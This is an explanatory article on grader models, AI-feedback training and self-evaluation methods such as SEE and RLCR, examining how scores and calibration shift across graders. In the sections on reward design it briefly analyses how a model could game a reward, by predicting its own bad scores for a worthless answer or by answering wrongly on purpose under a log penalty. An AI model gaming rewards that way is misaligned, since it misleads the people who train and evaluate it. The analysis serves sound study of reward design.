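# How the choice of grader model affects AI self-evaluation and training

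## What is a grader model, and where does its choice matter?

A grader model is a language model that scores or compares answers, usually those of another language model. Developers use graders because human raters are slow and expensive, and most requests to a chat system, such as drafting a letter or explaining a diagnosis, have no single right answer that a simple program could look up. Papers also call a grader a judge or a verifier, and call the practice "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model).

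A grader is a trained model used to measure the quality of answers, and two graders can disagree about the same answer. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) starts from the problem that swapping the grader can change a system's score even when its answers stay the same. On LLMBar, an adversarial set of 419 answer pairs, the smallest grader tested, Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B, picked the better answer 46% of the time, slightly below chance, while the much stronger GLM-5.1 did so 90% of the time. No grader came first on all four of the paper's datasets, which makes it hard to choose a single best one.

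### What goes in and what comes out

A grader receives text and returns text. The input contains instructions, the user's question and one or more answers to it. The output includes a verdict, which an ordinary program extracts.

In the simplest form the grader reads one answer and returns a number, say from 1 to 10. That takes a single call per answer, which suits large evaluations. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, warned early on that such absolute scores would probably shift more than comparisons do if the grader changed, though they put this forward as an expectation and not as a measured result. One can also get a finer number than the grader writes down. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, read off the probability of each score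 *i* for an answer *y* to a prompt *x*, and took the weighted average:

$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i \, P(i \mid y, x)$$

A grader that puts 60% on a 7 and 40% on an 8 thus returns 7.4.

In a pairwise comparison, the grader reads two answers to the same question and names the better one or declares a tie. This is easier for the grader than scoring because it doesn't need a fixed idea of what a score of 7 means. But it takes more grading, since the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, and ten systems make 45 pairs for every question. The order of the answers can also affect the verdict. When Zheng and colleagues took two similar answers from the same model and swapped their positions, GPT-4 kept its verdict 65% of the time and Claude-v1 only 24%. The usual remedy is to run the comparison twice, once in each order, and count a win only if both verdicts agree.

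A rubric replaces the overall verdict with a list of weighted criteria, often written for one particular prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training methods, reproduces a ten-item rubric for a museum curator who wants five obscure artifacts for an exhibit. Some criteria are close to checkable facts (exactly five artifacts, each from a different culture and period) and others are matters of taste (language that stimulates curiosity). Another template in the book gives criteria a weight from 1 to 5, with negative weights for common mistakes. Splitting up the judgement makes it easier to inspect, but it still depends on the grader, which decides whether an answer meets each criterion before a program combines the weights into a score.

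Any of these forms can include a reference answer for the grader to compare against, which can help a great deal. On ten mathematics questions, each tried in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials with the default prompt from Zheng and colleagues. When the prompt included a solution that GPT-4 had worked out separately, it accepted a wrong answer in 3 of 20. In practice, then, "the grader" means a model plus a prompt, and changing either can change the scores.

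### Three uses for the same number

The most visible use of a grader model is reporting results. MT-Bench, which Zheng and colleagues introduced, has 80 questions with one follow-up each. GPT-4 scores all 160 replies out of 10, and the average is the benchmark score. In the original table, GPT-4 itself ranked first with 8.99, while GPT-3.5 got 7.94 and Vicuna-13B, a small open model, got 6.39. Zheng and colleagues checked whether GPT-4 favoured its own replies. It gave itself a win rate about 10% higher than human raters did, but the researchers had too little data to say whether that was a real bias.

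Graders also supply rewards in training. The *policy* is the model being trained; formally, it is a probability distribution over all the answers the model might give to a prompt. A *rollout* is one answer sampled from that distribution during training, and the *reward* is a single number assigned to the rollout. In reinforcement learning, the model repeatedly generates several rollouts for a prompt, the grader scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. Many current methods replace the raw reward with the rollout's *advantage*, which is how much better it scored than the other rollouts for the same prompt.

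A grader's mistakes do more harm in training than in a benchmark. Anyone who kept the answers from a benchmark can score them again with a better grader, but mistakes made during training have already shaped the model, and re-scoring the old rollouts does not undo that.

The third, newer use is to train a model to predict the score a grader will give its own answer. This prediction is the model's *self-evaluation*. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, train small models to do this with a method they call Self-Evaluation Elicitation, using OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as the grader. A model that can predict its score could pick the best of several drafts, decline to answer when it expects a low score, or pass a difficult question to a stronger model, all without calling the grader. But GPT-5.4's scores are the training targets, so the model's self-evaluation counts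 as good to the extent that it agrees with them.

### How graders took over from human raters

Before grader models, the standard method was reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compared pairs of answers, typically tens of thousands of them, and a separate model learned to predict their choices. That model supplied the reward, so even then the reward did not come directly from people.

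In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic replaced human harmlessness labels with labels from a model, but kept human labels for helpfulness. They wrote roughly ten principles in plain language, showed a model two answers to a harmful request, and asked it which answer fitted a given principle better. They then used its choices to train the preference model that gave the reward. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to earlier ones that had learned harmlessness from human labels. The name for the general approach, *reinforcement learning from AI feedback*, comes from this paper.

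*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026), a survey for statisticians, describes the switch from human to AI feedback as replacing $P_{\text{human}}(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$, the probability that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ for prompt $x$, with $P_{\text{AI}}(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$, the same probability for an AI grader. The result depends on how close the two probabilities are and on how the gap between them affects the model being trained.

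Bai and colleagues had not compared AI and human feedback head to head across tasks. Lee and colleagues, at Google, did so a year later, using human raters to judge the results. For summarising, the starting point was a model fine-tuned on example summaries. Raters preferred the model trained on AI feedback to this starting model 71% of the time, against 73% for the model trained on human feedback. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. Neither difference was statistically significant. On harmlessness, the AI-trained model did better, with 88% harmless replies against 76%. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. They also tried training directly on the grader's 1-to-10 score, without an intermediate reward model, and this worked at least as well.

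Zheng and colleagues collected about 3,000 votes from 58 human judges, mostly graduate students, and found that GPT-4 agreed with them 85% of the time, while the humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. This result, the most quoted from this period, is the basis for the common claim that a strong grader matches human preferences "over 80%" of the time. It excludes ties and cases where GPT-4's verdict changed when the order of the answers changed. With those cases included, GPT-4's agreement with humans falls to 66% for comparisons and 60% for single scores. That is still about as often as the humans agreed with each other, but they did so only 63% of the time, and random guessing would give 33%.

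Later checks have narrowed the claim without overturning it. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) found good agreement between GPT-4.1 and human votes where people saw a clear winner. However, GPT-4.1 called a tie on only 4.25% of single-turn questions, and in 1,102 cases it preferred the answer that people had rejected. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) points out that the 2023 studies do not directly establish that smaller, locally run models are similarly reliable.

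Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. With enough data, human errors partly cancel out, but a grader's errors tend to go in the same direction, so more data from the same grader repeats them. He adds that AI feedback has not fully replaced human data at the larger companies, and that most teams don't need to train their own grader because the leading general models are already good at the task. That is sensible advice for any one team, but it also means that a lot of evaluation and training depends on models that a handful of companies own and can update whenever they like.

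### What a grader's name refers to

Most researchers use these models through an online interface, sending requests that name a model. The name can be a *snapshot*, which is a fixed version of a model, or an *alias*, whose underlying version the provider may change. OpenAI lists two names for GPT-5.4, the plain `gpt-5.4` and the dated snapshot `gpt-5.4-2026-03-05`. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, requests for `gpt-5.6` have gone to a model called `gpt-5.6-sol` since July 2026. Google's `gemini-flash-latest` alias moves to a new version with every release, after two weeks' notice by email. A long experiment that uses an alias could start with one grader and finish with another.

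A model's name doesn't reliably show whether it is an alias or a snapshot. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias but `claude-sonnet-4-6` is a snapshot, because the company stopped putting dates in its model names with the 4.6 generation. Anthropic promises that a snapshot's parameters stay the same, but the software around the model (request routing, safety filters, the code that samples words) can change, which occasionally causes small differences in behaviour. Every snapshot also has a retirement schedule.

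An *open-weight grader* avoids most of this. Its developer publishes the parameters, so anyone can keep a copy that no company can withdraw and run the same grader again years later. They still have to record the prompt and the software settings. The Qwen3 models that Yang and colleagues tested are open-weight.

### One answer, two graders

A hypothetical example shows how the choice of grader affects each of the three uses. A model answers a question about a rental contract and rates its own answer 8 out of 10. Grader A gives the answer a 7, and Grader B gives it a 4.

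The model's self-evaluation of 8 is one point above A's score, which most people would call accurate, but four points above B's, which makes the model look badly overconfident. The answer and the self-evaluation are the same in both cases. If this pattern held across a whole benchmark, the model would average 7 with grader A and 4 with grader B, and a reader comparing the two averages might conclude that the model had got much worse.

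The reward for this rollout would also be 7 or 4, depending on the grader, but the effect on training is less obvious. If B is simply strict and scores every rollout three points lower than A, a training method that compares rollouts with each other would learn the same thing from either grader. But suppose a second rollout for the same prompt gets 6 from A and 5 from B. Training with A would then make the first answer more likely, while training with B would make the second more likely. These scores don't show which grader is right, and finding out would take evidence other than a third grader's score.

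*Calibration* has two meanings in this literature, so the word "overconfident" is also ambiguous. In the older sense, a model is calibrated if the probabilities it states match how often it is correct. For example, about 80% of the answers it calls 80% likely to be correct would be correct. RLCR, a method that Zhang and colleagues adapt as their baseline, trains for this with the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). RLCR was built for tasks with known answers, such as mathematics.

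Zhang and colleagues use "calibration" differently, to mean how closely a model's self-scores match the scores a grader gives the same answers. The 8 in the example is a guess at the grader's score, not a probability. A model could be perfectly calibrated to grader B in this sense by predicting B's mistakes as well as its sound judgements, including a high mark for a fluent answer that gets the law wrong. Replacing the grader doesn't change the correct answer to an arithmetic problem, so a stated probability of being right is as accurate as it was before, but a self-score of 8 has to be checked again against the new grader's score.

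## How is a model trained to predict a grader's scores?

Training a model to predict a grader's scores builds on earlier work on whether models can tell when their own answers are correct. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), using tasks with checkable answers, such as trivia, arithmetic and short programs. A 52-billion-parameter model answered a question, then was given the question and its answer and had to label the answer true or false. The researchers took the probability it gave to "true" as its confidence. With no worked examples in the prompt, this confidence was poorly calibrated and stayed close to 50% for typical answers. With twenty examples it became reasonably accurate, and answers that the model rated above 50% were correct far more often than its answers overall.

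Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer it correctly. A model produced 30 answers to each trivia question, and the researchers used the share that were correct as the training target. They measured the predictions with AUROC, which shows how well a prediction separates two groups, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The 52-billion-parameter model scored 0.86 on new trivia questions. The skill carried over only partly to new kinds of question, as the same model, trained only on trivia, scored 0.61 on a story-completion task. Adding other tasks to the training, including story completion, raised this to 0.85.

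They note in a footnote that a model might learn how hard a question is in general rather than what it knows itself, a doubt that also applies to the later work. To test this, they compared two models of similar ability that had learned from different text. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's, but the effect was small.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to write down its confidence as a number after each answer. Ordinary reinforcement learning on checkable questions pays 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), subtracts the Brier score from that payment. With $z$ for the original payment and $q$ for the stated confidence, the reward is

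$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

If an answer has probability $p$ of being correct, the expected reward is $p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2$. This is highest when the model's stated probability $q$ equals $p$, which gives an expected reward of $p^2$. The model therefore does best by stating the true probability that its answer is correct and, because $p^2$ rises with $p$, by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

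Some penalties on bad confidence lack this second property. With the logarithmic penalty that forecasters often use, an answer with a 60% chance of being correct scores about −0.07 on average, even if the model states 60% confidence. A wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero scores 0, so the model would do better by getting the question wrong on purpose.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model answered 63.0% of questions correctly and had a calibration error of 0.37, meaning that its stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by 37 percentage points on average. With RLCR, it answered 62.1% correctly and had an error of 0.03. On six other datasets, the error was 0.46 with ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.21 with RLCR, so RLCR helped, but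 the model's confidence was still far from its accuracy.

A model that is right 62% of the time could state 62% confidence for every answer and have almost no calibration error, even though its confidence wouldn't separate good answers from bad ones. Damani and colleagues therefore also report AUROC, which was 0.50 after ordinary training and 0.69 after RLCR. They also tried a simple probe that estimates confidence from the model's internal state. It had a calibration error of only 0.10, but its AUROC was 0.55, barely above chance. Its Brier score of 0.24 was about what one would get by stating 63% for every answer.

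### From a correct answer to a grader's opinion

RLCR needs a known answer, which open-ended requests don't have. Self-Evaluation Elicitation (SEE), the method from Zhang and colleagues, uses GPT-5.4's scores instead. The model predicts five numbers rather than the probability of a yes-or-no outcome.

The five numbers come from *HelpSteer2*, a dataset that Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) built at NVIDIA. At least three people rated each answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity (how much intellectual depth the answer required) and verbosity (how much detail it gave). SEE uses a scale from 0 to 9. According to GPT-5.4's instructions, the human labels are the original ratings doubled, so none is higher than 8.

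The five attributes are not independent. In the human ratings, helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.94, so someone who knows one score can nearly always guess the other. Raters also agreed much more about helpfulness and correctness than about coherence and complexity. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, Wang and colleagues found agreement of 0.79 for helpfulness and correctness in the final data, but only about 0.43 for coherence and complexity.

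### One cycle of SEE

Training alternates between two phases. In the first, the model writes an answer followed by a marked block with its five self-scores. A program removes the block so that the self-scores can't influence the grader, GPT-5.4, which then scores the answer on the same five attributes. The answer itself can still contain claims to be correct. If the dataset has other answers to the same prompt, GPT-5.4 also receives those with their human scores, as a guide to the scale. The model being trained makes its prediction without them.

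The reward combines the quality of the answer, $q$, with the accuracy of the self-scores, $c$ (here $q$ no longer means confidence):

$$r = 0.7\,q + 0.3\,c, \qquad c = \left(1 - \frac{\text{MAE}}{9}\right)^2$$

A program computes $q$ by averaging GPT-5.4's scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence and dividing the result by 9. It leaves out complexity and verbosity because more of either isn't always better. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average gap between the self-score and the grader's score over all five attributes. If the block is missing or malformed, the reward is −1, however good the answer is.

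A model could try to exploit this reward by writing a worthless answer and correctly predicting its terrible scores, which would earn 0.30. But an answer that averages 4 out of 9 on the three quality attributes earns 0.31 even if its self-scores are as wrong as possible, so the trick doesn't increase the reward unless the model's honest answers are very poor.

Zhang and colleagues squared the accuracy term to put more pressure on large errors, so that a model couldn't earn most of the reward by predicting scores near the grader's average. Squaring does discourage such predictions, but it does so by making the penalty for large errors smaller relative to the penalty for small ones. When all five self-scores are off by one point, $c$ falls by 0.21, and when they are all off by four points, it falls by 0.69, which is 3.3 times as much. Without the square, it would fall four times as much. A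 model can therefore gain by risking a large error for a chance at an exact match. Suppose GPT-5.4 is equally likely to give an answer all 2s or all 8s. Predicting all 5s earns a $c$ of 0.44 either way, while predicting all 8s earns either 1 or 0.11, which averages 0.56. With a penalty on squared errors like the one in RLCR, the best prediction would be all 5s. A self-score from SEE is thus closer to a guess at one likely verdict than to an average over the possible ones.

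The second phase is supervised training on the answers collected in the first. A program replaces the model's self-scores with GPT-5.4's scores, and the model learns to produce those numbers after its own answer. Zhang and colleagues call this masked distillation because they mask out everything except the score tokens when computing the training loss. A single reward reflects only how close the model's five guesses were overall, whereas distillation gives the model GPT-5.4's score for each one.

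Most answers get middling scores, so a random sample would teach the model little about very good or very bad answers. The program therefore sorts the answers into 25 groups, one for each combination of an attribute and a score range (0–1, 2–3 and so on up to 8–9). It then draws from the groups in turn to collect up to 400 examples.

The whole cycle runs 15 times over the same 160 prompts. In each cycle, the model writes eight answers to each prompt, and GPT-5.4 scores all the well-formed ones. The method therefore needs a lot of grading despite the small number of prompts, with up to 19,200 scored answers in a full run.

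### The AK-47 example

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the effect by asking what type of rifle an AK-47 is. The untrained model, Qwen3-4B-Base, wrongly called it a bullpup rifle, which has its magazine behind the trigger. After SEE, the model correctly described it as a gas-operated, magazine-fed assault rifle.

| | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
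| Base model, self-scores | 8 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Base model, GPT-5.4's scores | 2 | 1 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| After SEE, self-scores | 8 | 8 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| After SEE, GPT-5.4's scores | 8 | 9 | 9 | 3 | 4 |

The gaps for the base model are 6, 7, 0, 2 and 2, so the MAE is 3.4 and $c$ is about 0.39. The quality term is 11/27, or 0.41, and the reward is about 0.40. After SEE, the gaps are 0, 1, 1, 0 and 2, so the MAE falls to 0.8 and $c$ rises to about 0.83. The reward rises to about 0.92.

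The model's self-scores hardly changed, although Zhang and colleagues present this as a case of better self-assessment. Only the complexity score moved, from 2 to 3. If the model had given the new answer its old self-scores, $c$ would already have been 0.79. Nearly all of the improvement came from the model writing a better answer, which came closer to deserving the high scores it had already been giving itself.

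The other example is more convincing. A user asked why the browser window in Anki, a flashcard program, kept shutting down. The base model suggested clearing cookies, which makes no sense for a desktop program, and again rated itself 8, 8, 8, 2, 2. GPT-5.4 gave it 2, 2, 8, 2, 4. After SEE, the answer was still mediocre, with scores of 5, 4, 8, 3, 7, but the model rated itself 5, 5, 7, 4, 6. The old self-scores would have given a $c$ of only 0.51, and the new ones gave 0.83.

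### Results under GPT-5.4

"Calibration" in these results is the average of $c$, the quantity that the training rewards. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues also trained an adapted version of RLCR, which is just the first phase of SEE. This training used about 5,000 prompts instead of 160. They tested on HelpSteer2's validation prompts and three sets of open-ended requests, AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and WildBench.

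| Calibration to GPT-5.4 | HelpSteer2 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.632 | 0.702 | 0.517 | 0.504 |
| Adapted RLCR | 0.675 | 0.716 | 0.547 | 0.541 |
| SEE | 0.731 | 0.746 | 0.609 | 0.609 |
| SEE, batch size 48 | 0.722 | 0.741 | 0.591 | 0.587 |
| SEE, distillation only | 0.696 | 0.713 | 0.606 | 0.601 |

On HelpSteer2, the rise from 0.632 to 0.731 means the typical error shrank from roughly 1.8 points per attribute to 1.3. Compared prompt by prompt, SEE's self-scores were more accurate than the base model's 70% of the time, with ties counting as half. Answer quality rose from 0.644 to 0.704 on HelpSteer2 but by less than 0.01 on each of the other three sets. In direct comparisons on those three, GPT-5.4 preferred SEE's answers to the base model's 52–59% of the time.

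The main SEE run used batches of 16 prompts and adapted RLCR used 48, so batch size could have explained the difference in their results. A second SEE run with batches of 48 kept a lead in calibration of 0.025 to 0.047. Its lead in quality mostly disappeared outside HelpSteer2. It tied with adapted RLCR on WildBench and fell slightly behind on AlpacaEval. Each condition is a single training run, so nobody knows how much these figures would vary between runs, but SEE's calibration was better on all four sets.

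Zhang and colleagues tested the method with one part removed at a time, which helps show how much of the gain came from better predictions rather than better answers. With distillation only, the model's answers on HelpSteer2 were no better than the base model's (0.642 against 0.644), but calibration rose to 0.696, about two thirds of the full gain. On Arena-Hard and WildBench, distillation alone gave nearly all of the gain. So the AK-47 pattern, where a better answer makes an old self-score look accurate, can't explain most of the improvement.

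However, distillation without the reinforcement learning phase lowered answer quality below the base model's on the three open-ended sets, for example from 0.560 to 0.464 on WildBench. The loss covers only the score tokens, but the model uses the same parameters to write its answers. In direct comparisons, GPT-5.4 still chose these answers over the base model's 47% to 50% of the time, so the scores may overstate the drop. Extending the loss to the whole response lowered quality on all four sets compared with full SEE. Replacing balanced sampling with random sampling worsened calibration by 0.009 to 0.024 and made little difference to quality on the open-ended sets.

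Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with an older model, Llama-3-8B-Base. With SEE, its calibration on HelpSteer2 rose from 0.501 to 0.749, slightly higher than Qwen's final figure. Its calibration also rose from 0.380 to 0.511 on Arena-Hard and from 0.369 to 0.531 on WildBench.

### Was the ability already there?

The paper's title claims that self-evaluation "is already there" in base models and that training only brings it out. As evidence, Zhang and colleagues offer two measurements from before training. Qwen's calibration was between 0.50 and 0.70, which they describe as well above random guessing. On HelpSteer2, GPT-5.4's score was among Qwen's five most probable digits 77% of the time.

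The 77% should be interpreted with care, because five digits picked at random from the ten would include the right score half the time. A fixed set of digits can do much better than that if the grader uses some scores more than others. In the two examples above, nine of the ten scores that GPT-5.4 gave the base model's answers are even numbers, so a model that always ranked 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 highest would have scored 90%. A model could therefore get a high figure without judging the answer at all, though two hand-picked examples can't show whether this holds across the whole dataset.

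The calibration figures have a similar problem, because the average $c$ from random guessing depends on how GPT-5.4's scores were spread. Picking each self-score at random from 0 to 9 would give an average of about 0.53 if GPT-5.4 only gave 4s and 5s, and about 0.27 if it only gave 0s and 9s. Qwen's 0.50 and 0.52 on WildBench and Arena-Hard are within this range, as are Llama's starting figures on the same sets, so they may not beat random guessing.

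A baseline that always predicts the grader's usual score for each attribute is harder to beat than random guessing, because graders often use only part of their scale. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that several graders gave preferred answers more than 8 out of 10 and rejected answers only slightly less, with frequent ties. Kadavath and colleagues had the same problem with small models that wrote programs. Almost all of the programs were wrong, so a model could get a good Brier score by predicting failure every time.

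Zhang and colleagues report no such baseline, but the human ratings in HelpSteer2 allow a rough estimate. After doubling, the standard deviations of the five attributes average 1.86 points. Always guessing each attribute's median would therefore miss by at most that much on average, giving a calibration of at least 0.63. The base model's calibration on HelpSteer2 is 0.632. The match doesn't prove that Qwen was guessing, because the HelpSteer2 ratings are human scores for other models' answers, and GPT-5.4's scores for Qwen's answers could be more or less spread out. But it does make 0.632 weak evidence of an existing ability. The two examples also give little evidence of one, since the base model gave itself 8, 8, 8, 2, 2 both times and would have been more accurate giving 5 for everything.

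Work on a related task also suggests that it is hard to do much better than predicting the usual score. *RPRA* (Ashley, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) asked eleven models to predict, before answering, whether a grader would call their answer great, ok or bad. Without help, the smaller models typically did no better than random guessing. They improved greatly when each model was given a "report card" listing its most frequent grade on each of five datasets. Fine-tuning on the grader's verdicts did about as well or better, raising accuracy by 52 percentage points for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model but only 7 for an 8-billion one. Ashley and colleagues note that prediction was strongest for the small models, whose grades were also the most concentrated. Much of what these models needed to learn may have been their usual grade.

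Their result doesn't directly contradict SEE's, since Qwen predicted its scores after writing the answer and had examples in its prompt. But those examples contain self-scores, so a model could pick up typical values from them without assessing its own answer.

The evidence that the model can judge its own answers is stronger after training than before it. When Zhang and colleagues broke the results down by GPT-5.4's score, the base model was less accurate at the extremes, while SEE stayed accurate across the range. A model that always gave the same self-scores would be accurate only near those values. But without a baseline that always predicts GPT-5.4's usual scores, we can't tell how much of the rise from 0.632 to 0.731 came from learning GPT-5.4's habits, such as how verbose it usually rates short answers, and how much came from learning to recognise bad answers. This matters for the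 uses they have in mind, because a model that gives every draft the same score can't pick the best one, even if that score is close to the grader's average. Zhang and colleagues don't report a rank correlation, which would show whether answers with higher self-scores also get higher scores from GPT-5.4.

Even a good rank correlation would not show whether the model knows anything special about its own work. The model writes its self-scores after its answer, so it can read the answer and may judge it as it would anyone else's. Kadavath and colleagues' comparison of two models suggests a test in which Qwen predicts GPT-5.4's scores for both its own answers and Llama's. If its predictions were equally accurate for both, SEE would have trained Qwen to imitate GPT-5.4's grading without giving it any special knowledge of its own answers.

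## Does a self-evaluation fitted to one grader hold under other graders?

Zhang and colleagues trained their models with GPT-5.4 as the only grader. To test whether the self-scores also matched other graders, they had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite score the same answers on the same five attributes. These were *held-out graders*, meaning they supplied no rewards or targets during training. The table shows Qwen's calibration to each grader before and after SEE.

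| Base model → SEE | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 0.632 → 0.731 | 0.585 → 0.670 | 0.651 → 0.709 |
| AlpacaEval | 0.702 → 0.746 | 0.609 → 0.704 | 0.650 → 0.690 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.517 → 0.609 | 0.443 → 0.551 | 0.522 → 0.612 |
| WildBench | 0.504 → 0.609 | 0.430 → 0.564 | 0.524 → 0.620 |

SEE's gain over the base model carried over to both held-out graders. Across the four benchmarks, it was 0.044 to 0.105 under GPT-5.4, 0.085 to 0.134 under Claude and 0.040 to 0.096 under Gemini. The gain was larger under Claude than under GPT-5.4 on three benchmarks. Under Gemini it was smaller on all four, but by less than 0.01 on three of them. Both sets of gains should have been much smaller if Qwen had only learned GPT-5.4's quirks. Adapted RLCR scored between the base model and SEE in all eight held-out comparisons.

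The exception is HelpSteer2, which also supplied the training prompts. There Qwen's calibration rose by 0.099 under GPT-5.4, the training grader, compared with 0.085 under Claude and 0.058 under Gemini. The gap was larger for Llama-3-8B, whose calibration rose by 0.248 under GPT-5.4 and 0.157 under Gemini, whereas on the other three benchmarks it rose more under Gemini. The quality scores for Qwen's answers on HelpSteer2 also improved most under GPT-5.4, by 0.060 compared with 0.024 under Claude and 0.036 under Gemini. So on prompts like those in training, some of the improvement seems to be specific to GPT-5.4. That could include preference leakage, where a grader favours models trained on its own output. With only single training runs to compare, these differences could also be chance.

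For Llama, SEE again beat adapted RLCR, and adapted RLCR beat the base model, in quality and calibration on every benchmark under both held-out graders, with one exception. On Arena-Hard, with Gemini as the grader, SEE's win-rate against the base model's answers was 0.552 and adapted RLCR's was 0.557. This tiny difference concerns the answers rather than the self-scores.

### Ranking and level

A model's self-evaluation can improve under every grader and still match one grader's scores more closely than another's. On HelpSteer2, SEE's calibration was 0.731 under GPT-5.4, 0.670 under Claude and 0.709 under Gemini, which corresponds to typical errors of roughly 1.3, 1.6 and 1.4 points per attribute. Training isn't the only reason for the gap, since the base model also matched Claude less well than GPT-5.4 on every benchmark.

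A simpler reason is that Claude is stricter. On AlpacaEval, Claude gave SEE's answers an average score of about 5.9 out of 9 across helpfulness, correctness and coherence, while GPT-5.4 gave them 7.1 and Gemini 7.6. A model that predicted GPT-5.4's scores exactly would therefore overestimate Claude's scores on these attributes by about 1.2 points on average.

A simplified example shows why this matters for some uses and not others. Suppose a model writes four drafts, and each draft gets one score instead of five. Grader B scores every draft exactly one point lower than grader A does. Model X predicts A's scores perfectly, while model Y gives every draft a 5.

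| | Draft 1 | Draft 2 | Draft 3 | Draft 4 | Calibration to A | Calibration to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A | 8 | 6 | 5 | 3 | | |
| Grader B | 7 | 5 | 4 | 2 | | |
| Model X, self-scores | 8 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Model Y, self-scores | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

X's self-scores have a perfect rank correlation with both graders' scores, but its calibration falls from 1.00 to 0.79 when B replaces A. Y's self-scores don't indicate which draft is best, yet its calibration stays the same. If B were three points stricter than A instead of one, X's calibration would be 0.44, below Y's 0.56. Whether calibration drops under a new grader therefore doesn't show whether the self-scores are informative.

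Choosing the best of several drafts needs only the ranking, so X can do it equally well for either grader. Withholding answers below a fixed score needs the level. With a cut-off of 5, X would withhold only draft 4, although B also scores draft 3 below 5. Sending the weakest tenth of all answers to a stronger model needs only a ranking, but one across different prompts. A model whose tax advice is usually worse than its poems could do this well by scoring the tax advice lower, and still be unable to rank two drafts of the same poem. SEE reports no rank correlation of either kind, so its results are evidence about the level but not about the ranking.

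Some evidence from a related task suggests that ranking transfers more easily than calibration. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B to predict whether eight different models had answered questions correctly. They trained it on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and then tested it on trivia. It separated right answers from wrong ones as well as a predictor trained on trivia did, with an AUROC of 0.896 against 0.895. But its stated probabilities were less accurate, with a calibration error of 0.105 against 0.023. Fitting a correction curve to 5% of the trivia data, or about 700 answers, reduced the error to 0.031.

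Xiao and colleagues changed the questions rather than the grader, but the same repair should work for a grader that is consistently stricter or more lenient. The new grader would score a few hundred answers, and those scores would be used to fit a curve from the old self-scores to the new scores. The curve can't restore a lost ranking or fix errors that go in opposite directions for different kinds of answer.

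*Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) gives an example of such cancelling errors. For computer-security answers from Qwen3-8B to which a predictor had assigned 70–80% confidence, the average confidence of 76.1% was close to the actual accuracy of 74.7%. But only 50.0% of the answers were correct when the model's written reasoning had compared several plausible options, against 90.6% of the rest. These figures are imprecise because they come from fewer than 100 answers, but the same could easily happen when a grader changes. With Claude as the grader, a self-score could be too high on long answers and too low on short ones, yet look accurate on average.

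### A general sense of quality?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model learned "a transferable notion of quality" and not just one grader's preferences. The held-out results are consistent with this, but some less interesting changes would also produce them.

One possible explanation is that the answers got better and, as in the AK-47 example, came closer to justifying self-scores that were already high. This can't be the main explanation for Qwen when Claude is the grader. Claude's quality scores rose by only about 0.2 points out of 9, which would reduce the average error over the five attributes by about 0.12 points even if every self-score had been too high. The actual reduction was roughly 0.5 to 0.9 points. This estimate leaves out any change in the answers' complexity or verbosity, which the quality score doesn't cover. When Gemini is the grader, better answers could explain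 more than half of the gain on HelpSteer2, but less on the other benchmarks.

Better answers are a much stronger explanation for Llama's gain. Gemini's quality score for Llama's HelpSteer2 answers rose from 0.529 to 0.752, which is 2 points out of 9 on each of the three attributes. Even if Llama's self-scores had not changed, that rise could have reduced the average error by 1.2 points, more than the actual reduction of about 0.9. So Llama's gain under Gemini on HelpSteer2 may not involve any improvement in self-assessment. On Arena-Hard and WildBench, better answers could account for less than half of the gain.

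Zhang and colleagues used only GPT-5.4 to score the distillation-only version of Qwen. Having Claude and Gemini score its answers too would show directly whether the self-evaluation transfers to other graders when the answers don't improve.

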